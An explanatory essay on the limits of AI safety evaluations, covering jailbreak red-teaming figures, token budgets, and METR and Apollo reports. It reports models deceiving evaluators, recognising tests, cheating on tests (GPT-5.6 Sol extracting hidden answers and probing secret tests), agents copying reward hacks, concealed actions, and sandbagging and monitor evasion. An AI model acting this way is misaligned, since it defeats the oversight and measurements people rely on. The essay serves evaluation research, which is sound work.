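The institute's next results were for GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's report on the model, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, and the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Repeated rounds are more informative than a single time to failure because they show that fixing one jailbreak didn't make the next one hard to find.

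OpenAI published a different measure for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on a given set of attacks, but it can't be converted into hours of red-teaming, because an attacker would start with the kinds of request that make up the other 8.5%.

### Counting attempts

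Public competitions usually record attempts rather than hours. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing confidential information. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in 29 attempts. Every model failed repeatedly. A single query produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries produced nearly all of them on most models. These success rates are much higher than one in 29, presumably because the queries used attacks that had already worked for someone.

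Paid red teaming of leading models has produced success rates ranging from one in 29 attempts to one in 198,000. This difference of nearly seven thousand times comes partly from better defences and partly from what the testers had to achieve. Getting an agent to break one rule once is far easier than finding a method that works across a whole class of weapons questions.

Results for a single model can differ almost as much. In June 2026, SC Media summarised Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5. A public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work had produced no universal jailbreak and two methods that worked only on particular tasks. In the same month, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Fable 5 with no human expert involved. The attacks needed only one or two rounds of refinement to produce 702 answers that a panel confirmed as harmful. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme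 and has an interest in advertising its results, had collected 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 before its access ended, compared with 130 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7.

These results are compatible, because a system can give hundreds of isolated harmful answers and still resist a general method for 1,000 hours. But they make comparisons between models harder to trust. In Anthropic's automated hacking tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Franco's strongest attack succeeded on 6.1% of requests to Fable 5 and 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded less often against Fable 5 in both tests, but the difference was tenfold in Anthropic's and less than twofold in Franco's.

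### The shape of the curve

In these records, testers begin finding isolated failures almost immediately, but they go a long time without finding a universal jailbreak and then find one or two near the end. A short inspection covers only the first hours, so it will usually find something minor and can easily miss the most serious flaw.

The 2025 demonstration shows the late steps most clearly. All four people who passed every level did so in the last two of its seven days. If successes had come at a constant rate and people had worked equally hard every day, the chance of all four falling in those two days would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Participants probably didn't work equally hard every day, since Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. They also had to pass the easier levels first. Both explanations mean that the chance of success in a given hour changed during the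 week.

Learning is one reason to doubt a constant rate. Reviewers who spend three days getting their software to work are in the learning phase that Jonsson and Olovsson described, and their first ten hours are much less productive than ten hours in the second week. Suppose every team needs 15 hours to get started, then 25 more on average to find a jailbreak. The average is still 40 hours, as in the earlier example, but no team will find a jailbreak in a ten-hour test.

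Differences between systems have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the systems take 4 hours to break on average and the other half take 76. The average is again 40, but only 48% of ten-hour tests will be clean. A clean result is also more informative, because the system is probably one of the harder ones, and the team should expect to need about 70 more hours rather than 40. Differences in skill between teams have a similar effect, except that a clean result may then only mean that the team was weak.

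If finding a flaw takes 40 hours on average, a ten-hour test could find nothing 48%, 78% or 100% of the time, depending on how search times are distributed. To tell which figure applies, reviewers would need the times of many separate searches, including failed ones, and published records rarely give them.

The rate of new findings can also fall as testers use up the methods they know, much as finding new bugs with the same fuzzer takes exponentially more resources. It jumps when someone invents a new method. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that Anthropic's result of 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak came out in January 2026, and that UK AISI developed a new automated attack in February. UK AISI says this attack produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours that testers spent before February are therefore weak evidence about how long an attacker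 with the new method would need.

### What a longer time to failure is worth

When the time to a first jailbreak rises from ten minutes to seven hours, people who would try a trick from the internet and then give up no longer succeed. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own expert to develop a similar attack. Companies also have more time to notice someone who keeps setting off the filters, and to investigate the account or update the defence. Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged during the 2025 demonstration, so its testers didn't face updated defences.

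The demonstration also had a grader, so participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. A real attacker with the same skill may therefore need more hours than the published figures.

Cost can be a more useful measure than hours when much of the work is automated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimates differed by more than a factor of 100. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That expense could deter a petty criminal but wouldn't stop a well-funded group, and the estimate covers only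 the attacks that FAR.AI tried.

The difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak protects the public only until somebody finds one and shares the method. Suppose a jailbreak takes an average of 5,000 hours to find, with the same chance of success in every hour of searching. Four reviewers who spend a combined 480 hours have a 91% chance of finding nothing. If a thousand people each spend ten hours trying after release, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them finds it.

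## How test results change with effort and setting

When a model fails an ability test, or testers fail to find a jailbreak, it may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. Researchers can check this by retesting the same model with better tools, more computing power or a different setting.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Evaluators can improve a model's test results by giving it clearer instructions and better tools, picking the best of several answers, or putting it in a scaffold, which is software that guides it through repeated steps. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power.

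The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and the score it could get with better elicitation. Anthropic measured part of this gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a test of making a piece of code run faster, the model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about eight hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. Reviewers who had only the standard scaffold would have reported the lower figure.

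The time people get to work with a model can also affect test results. Anthropic ran trials in which people wrote virology protocols with a model's help. Those who used Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.61 for those who used the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the scores don't show whether the newer model was less helpful.

### Larger token budgets

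A token budget is the number of tokens an agent may use on a task before the evaluators stop it. Evaluators used to lose little by keeping budgets small, because many models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that this began to change for hacking tasks in November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on its own private exercises. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks remained unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

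Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At a steady rate, that is a little over five points per doubling. A team that checked its result by doubling the budget once would see the score rise from 5% to about 10%, and could easily conclude that the budget hardly mattered.

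AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, this limit was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the human time, so agents with a fixed budget run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. For example, AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

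Small token budgets also understate progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI estimated that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Reviewers who keep last year's budget to compare models fairly may underestimate how much better the new model is.

Tests with large token budgets are fairly cheap. An average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Finding enough time is harder. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs per model should in theory take about a day. But an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, because METR also has to set up access, restart broken runs and check for cheating.

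### Where extra tokens help

Hacking is unusually well suited to long attempts, because an agent can see whether an attack worked and try again. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in fields other than hacking. They let the models submit many answers and summarised the models' earlier work when it no longer fitted in memory. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest compute budget evaluators typically use and the study's much larger one.

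| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
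| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

How much a larger token budget improves results depends on the starting budget. TerminalBench appears insensitive to budget here because evaluators already use up to 7.3 million tokens for it. AISI's article reports that raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

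*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took finished runs by security agents and calculated how they would have scored if a lower budget had stopped them earlier. Success on a set of hacking exercises rose with the budget, but extra budget brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive exercise that involved searching through logs. The agent often used the extra budget to run more searches after it had already missed the key clue.

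### When a low score becomes a rough upper limit

If an agent solves a task within one million tokens, letting it continue to ten million does not undo that success. The share of tasks solved at some point during a run can therefore only stay the same or rise as the budget grows, so a score from a short test is a lower limit on ability, provided that the successes are genuine and the sample is large enough to rule out luck.

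The lower limit also applies only if somebody can recognise the right answer. A hacker can test whether an exploit works, but a patient asking for medical advice usually can't tell which of five answers is best. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for the best answer in each run. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, because models sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Anthropic similarly saw that Opus 4.6 sometimes introduced bugs by continuing to change code that already worked.

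Reviewers who claim an upper limit need evidence that the score has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if the last doubling of the token budget adds less than about 0.3 percentage points, which is equivalent to less than one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, as were all ten models in AISI's hacking exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget.

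A flat curve is weak evidence if it comes from few runs. The FrontierMath test had 12 problems with five runs each, or 60 runs per model in each version of the test. One late success would have added 1.7 points, so a flat curve means that none of the 60 runs first succeeded during the last doubling. By the rule of three, the true gain per doubling could still be as high as five points, about the same as in AISI's illustration. The uncertainty is even larger because runs on the same problem are not independent.

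Reviewers also have to rule out other causes of a plateau. A limit on the number of steps can stop an agent long before it runs out of tokens. The model may also benefit from a different kind of effort. HealthBench scores barely rose with more tokens, but letting models revise their answers raised the share of runs that passed by 14 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, but only nine when it wasn't.

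Results can level off because the test has run out of hard tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a levelling-off near that point would reveal little about the model. A sandbagging model could also produce a flat curve at any budget. In the sandbagging game, only further training exposed the model that underperformed on most tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests another check: comparing abilities that normally go together, since a model that did well across biology but badly on the dangerous parts would stand out.

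A model that fails after running out of tokens won't necessarily do better with a larger budget. In joint international tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model's failures on a set of hacking exercises came when it ran out of tokens, but larger budgets hardly improved its success rate. It was probably spending the tokens on approaches that didn't work.

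Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on The Last Ones is closer to a real upper limit. Its score levelled off at a low value with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, while several newer models were still improving. More tokens alone probably wouldn't have let Sonnet 4.5 finish that attack. A better scaffold or further training might have, so the result is only a rough upper limit for one way of using the model.

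### When the model recognises a test

More effort is less useful if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (2025), Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reports on its tests of GPT-5 before release. The model acted deceptively in 2.5% of samples, averaged over 24 test environments, compared with 5.1% for the earlier model o3. Apollo then used o3 to review GPT-5's written reasoning. In 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how the task would be graded or which behaviour would be rewarded. In 14%, it recognised a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether it would behave honestly and ethically. Apollo said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than elsewhere.

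Apollo has withdrawn its claim to have evidence that recognising an alignment test made GPT-5 behave better. GPT-5 had deceived less often in samples where it recognised such a test, but this pattern came from differences between environments.

Suppose Apollo runs a model 1,000 times in each of two environments. One is obviously a test and offers little reason to lie, while the other is realistic and offers more reason to lie. In the obvious one, the model recognises the test in 800 runs and lies in 1% of runs. In the realistic one, it recognises the test in 50 runs and lies in 10%. Within each environment, the model lies at the same rate whether or not it recognises the test. But when the results are pooled, it lies in 1.5% of the runs where it recognised the test and in 8.4% of the others.

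Apollo also adopted a stricter definition of deception in one environment, which cut the rate there from 57% to 2.1%. The earlier, looser definition had contributed to the original pattern. A short inspection that ended with the first analysis would have produced the wrong explanation.

How much evaluation awareness weakens a clean result depends on which runs it affects. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of runs, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in a random 48% of 100 runs, the reviewers still have 52 useful runs and a 93% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If it recognises every scenario in which it would otherwise misbehave, they won't see the misbehaviour in any number of runs. Apollo found that awareness varied greatly between environments, so an average of 14% or 48% doesn't show which case applies.

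*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. UK AISI found no sabotage, but the models could reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when asked. They may have behaved well because they recognised the test, though the study doesn't establish this.

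A model may also consider whether it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's activations suggested it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Reviewers with black-box access can't make this measurement.

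Apollo declined to draw a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Preliminary tests had revealed no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo said it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic's report for treating this as a footnote. The criticism seems fair, since Apollo could easily have published a clean result that sounded reassuring. METR (2026) also recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply after reviewing Anthropic's assessment of the risks from Opus 4.6.

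To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, investigators would need to change that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes too. Apollo suggests making versions of the same environment that look more or less like tests, or inserting and removing thoughts about being tested in the model's reasoning. Both take longer than running an existing set of tests.

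### Agents that see each other's work

Small changes in a task can also alter behaviour. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5 had to report measurements to an auditor who could shut the organisation down. It reported a false value in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the instructions added that nothing mattered besides its goal.

Other agents can have a much larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

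When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An inspector who tested single agents would therefore have reported a rate of 7%, which was accurate for that setting but less than a tenth of the rate for a team in which one cheat had got through. More single-agent runs would have made the 7% figure more precise but would not have revealed the higher team rate.

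Working alone doesn't fully explain the low rate, though. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. In a team with an empty file and without that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. An inspector testing a single agent could have found much of the problem by copying the sentence from the real working instructions.

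Rejecting the cheats did not always stop them from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated themselves. If a company truthfully told inspectors that its automated reviewer catches more than 99% of cheats, the inspectors could wrongly infer that cheating won't spread.

Cheating also carried over to new work. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. An inspector who starts every test in a new conversation would miss most of this effect.

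Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If those were independent random trials, they would support an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of cheating. An inspector who happened to pick only the second problem would have got a misleading result despite the large sample.

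The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a single-agent inspection would have given the right impression here. But Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would begin in a company's own teams.

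### When the system knows more than the grader

Reviewers can also mark answers wrongly, even when they choose a good setting and allow enough effort. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could use the web and run its own programs.

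Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several correct answers wrong. When they looked closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Each faulty solution had lowered the score by two percentage points. Reviewers with a week and nobody to consult might have reported the supposed mistakes as limits on Astra's ability.

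In a review of dangerous abilities, a reviewer may record a failure because they don't recognise a working method for breaking into a network, which makes the system look safer than it is. Running the attack can show whether the method works. Reviewers can't safely do the same with a biological protocol, so they may have to rely on experts, even though the model's answer may include details about some step that those experts don't know.

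Automated graders can have this problem too. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a much older and weaker model, to grade answers on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. They describe the HealthBench plateau as a result under their grading setup. Part of the plateau could occur because the grader fails to recognise better answers, but their experiment can't show whether it does.

*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a matching numerical answer alone doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid, and recommends checking the reference solutions and scoring criteria at each update. Chandra and colleagues had chosen answers that were hard to guess, so a match in their test was good evidence of a correct result.

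Reviewers are also more likely to recheck results that surprise them. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, and five thought it likely or already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. It found that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold and the rest had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. The corrections may all have been right, but Anthropic doesn't describe going back to the other eleven, and rechecking only the five could lower the number who believed the model could do the job but not raise it.

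## What evaluation reports say about their own limits

METR has evaluated models in partnership with their developers since 2023, and its list of these reports shows that the work has grown. It had about a week with GPT-4.5 before OpenAI released that model in February 2025. For o3, released in April, METR warned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple scaffolds, and that more elicitation could produce higher scores. It had four weeks with GPT-5 before that model's release in August.

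METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two kinds of evidence that METR added in its GPT-5 evaluation. An AI monitor checked the model's written reasoning for signs of underperformance or cheating, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters METR couldn't examine for itself. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. They also let readers see how much of the conclusion depended on OpenAI.

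### What a time horizon measures

Many of METR's reports give a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR used 170 tasks, ranging from short software steps to research engineering problems. Most of the task lengths came from contractors who had done the tasks. METR had the model attempt the tasks, fitted a curve to its success rate against task length, and found the length at which the curve crossed 50%.

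The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it would succeed on about half of tasks that take a person that long. For 80% success, the task length fell to about half an hour. If the curve is a standard logistic one in the logarithm of task length, those two points imply that the model would still succeed on about 16% of 20-hour tasks, so a time horizon isn't a limit beyond which a model always fails. It also doesn't measure how long a model can keep working.

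METR's time horizon estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes had a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects different models in similar ways. If the task set is unusually easy, the estimates for every model will be too high. METR can therefore compare two models with more confidence than it can state the horizon of either.

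### From a score to a forecast

In the Codex-Max evaluation, METR set out its whole argument about whether another six months of development at OpenAI could lead to either of two dangers. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people.

Codex-Max's measured horizon was a small improvement on GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, in line with earlier progress. METR then looked for reasons why the score might be much too low.

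METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond five million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and another that automatically condenses the model's earlier work. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, although METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks. METR then read failed runs and identified seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the model's time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, but GPT-5's rose by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

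Cheating had a similar effect. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed that 14 were cheating and scored those as failures. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheats by other models. If this model's cheats looked like theirs, it probably missed only about one. Counting the cheats as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing that and removing the faulty tasks gave 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

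Sandbagging was harder to rule out, and METR described its evidence as weak. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming, but only 31 of them came from its tests of research ability, and 11 of those were from an earlier version. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Allowing for what the monitor misses, a clean result from 31 runs gives an upper bound, by the rule of three, of about 12% on the share of such runs in which the model reasons about sandbagging. This bound does not cover sandbagging that the model never writes about.

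METR then repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and projected each one to April 2026. It also moved the whole forecast forward by 60 days because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model that long before the release. The high end of the forecast was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR adopted 20 hours as a more cautious limit.

METR then asked whether a model with a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous, either by speeding up researchers tenfold or through rogue replication. A tenfold speedup would require almost complete automation of the engineering work, because in at least some areas checking code takes people more than a tenth of the time it takes to write it. If people still had to check the code, work in those areas would be less than ten times faster even if the AI wrote it instantly. Rogue replication would require an agent to work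 reliably against people trying to catch it, and METR had found that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. METR concluded that the risk over the next six months was low if the trend held. It did not assess misuse, such as help with weapons, or whether the model was aligned.

The evaluation took two weeks, but much of the testing had to fit into a shorter period. METR got an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

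### If one of OpenAI's assurances is false

METR listed five groups of statements from OpenAI that it had assumed to be true without verifying them. Each group supports a different part of the argument, and a false statement in a group would weaken the part it supports.

OpenAI said that it hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If that was wrong, the argument would fail, because the model might be capable of much more than its measured score of 2 hours 42 minutes. The transcripts METR read for signs of sandbagging would also be poor evidence, because training could have removed the signs.

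Other assurances concerned whether the model might be unexpectedly good at deceiving evaluators. OpenAI said that the abilities METR measured were consistent with the increase in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. METR used these assurances to argue that the model probably couldn't mislead its evaluators without leaving evidence. Without them, the figure of 2 hours 42 minutes might still be correct, but the check for sandbagging would be much weaker.

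OpenAI also said that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR needed this assurance because it had tested only three scaffolds and couldn't otherwise rule out that OpenAI had a much better one. A difference that large between scaffolds is plausible, since an experimental scaffold later more than doubled the speedup that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in one of Anthropic's tests. If an undisclosed technique lengthened the model's horizon by half, the high end of the forecast would reach about 20 hours, which was METR's cautious limit. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short to be dangerous, but it didn't say how long a dangerous one would be.

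The model might also have interfered with the evidence. OpenAI said it didn't rely on Codex-Max for critical safety work or evaluations, and that people oversaw any security-critical work the model did. If this was false, METR's own test results could still be valid, but the benchmark scores and other information OpenAI supplied would be less trustworthy, even if everyone at the company had answered honestly.

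The last group supported the 20-hour limit, and OpenAI's information about it was confidential. METR had chosen the 60-day allowance before it received this information. If OpenAI had actually had an equally capable model for six months, the forecast would need another four months of growth. At the faster of the two historical rates METR considered, horizons double in four months, so the 13 hours 25 minutes would become almost 27 hours. The forecast would be wrong, although the measured score and all the checks on it would still be right.

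Some of these assurances are easier for outsiders to test than others. After the release, outsiders can try better scaffolds and may discover that METR's score was too low, but they can't learn from the public model how long OpenAI had a similar one internally. A reviewer with a few days to check a company's statements should probably start with those that nobody can check later.

### When the tasks became too easy

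METR's argument about Codex-Max depended on tests that the model could fail. METR checked this by combining the best result any model had achieved on each task, as though one agent had achieved them all. That agent would have a time horizon of about ten hours, or more than 15 hours without the faulty tasks, so the tests could still measure scores above Codex-Max's.

By March 2026, when METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window, the best models were already near the 16-hour limit beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR reported that it couldn't set an upper bound and would need more hard tasks to do so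 by testing alone.

METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and make poor choices in an open-ended research problem. The results also fitted the trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic suggested the same. METR added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

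Failures in particular attempts don't set an upper limit, though, so for that METR had to rely mainly on the trend and on Anthropic.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three time horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released later in June 2026, created a different measurement problem. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests.

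When METR scored the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40). Leaving them out raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it beyond 270 hours. Counting cheating as success instead of failure therefore multiplied the estimate by at least 24. The same change had multiplied Codex-Max's estimate by about 1.4.

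The three scoring rules rest on different guesses about what Sol could have done honestly. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task, when it may just have found an easier way. Scoring it as a success assumes the model could have worked out the answer it got by cheating. Leaving the attempt out avoids both mistakes, but METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

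METR said it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. To get one, it would have needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, or instructions that made Sol cheat less. METR noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't have solved the problem, because Sol could have cheated in those too.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

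The narrower conclusion has good support. A model far ahead of its competitors would probably do unusually well on many tests, so its ordinary scores on other tests are evidence that the 270-hour figure was much too high. Cheating on those tests is unlikely to have hidden a leap, since undetected cheating would raise the scores. Progress has also been fairly regular for years, which is a reason to expect the same of the next model.

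How much the scores add depends on whether the benchmarks could have revealed a leap. Suppose one new model in 20 makes a leap that puts it far ahead of the trend. If such a model would get ordinary scores only 20% of the time, while other models get them 90% of the time, seeing ordinary scores lowers the chance of a leap from 5% to about 1%. But if the benchmarks are so easy that a model far ahead would get ordinary scores 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 4.5%. Nearly all the confidence that there was no leap then comes from the trend, which can't show whether a particular model has departed from it.

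Concluding that a model "can't automate AI research" because it is "not far beyond the state of the art" assumes that the best existing models couldn't automate it either. METR had tested Mythos 5 earlier that month without finding an upper bound, and its view of that model also relied on the trend and on the developer. If all the leading models had improved faster than expected at the same time, comparing them with each other wouldn't have revealed it.

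So METR had reasonable grounds to think a huge leap unlikely, but few of them came from its own tests of Sol. Citing the evaluation as a test that showed Sol fell below the Critical threshold overstates what those tests established. A later measurement does count against the highest figure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks.

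OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which Sol cheated or concealed what it had done. METR also drew some reassurance from these incidents, taking them as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring would detect worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

METR's reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A drop in detected incidents can mean that a model behaves better or that it hides more, and a count of incidents isn't enough to tell which. The inference from incidents that OpenAI caught to more serious ones is weaker, because Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open. Catching it shows that the monitoring works on open misbehaviour, but is little evidence that it would catch a model that takes care to leave no trace. METR itself said that an ordinary evaluation before release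 can't establish whether models are learning to evade the monitoring, because that takes deep access to internal systems.

### The September reports

By September 2026, METR was relying more on what developers told it. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) supplemented that evidence with its own tests, run over ten business days.

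METR (2026) had ten days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, which was released on 22 September. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR said it hadn't tried to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment.

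Ten business days is half of what the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But for a question about research inside Anthropic, another ten days of sending requests to the model might have helped less than a day with the company's internal data. Tests of a model can show whether it completes a research task, but not how much the company uses it or whether something else, such as a shortage of chips, is holding up the company's researchers.

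### Other evaluators

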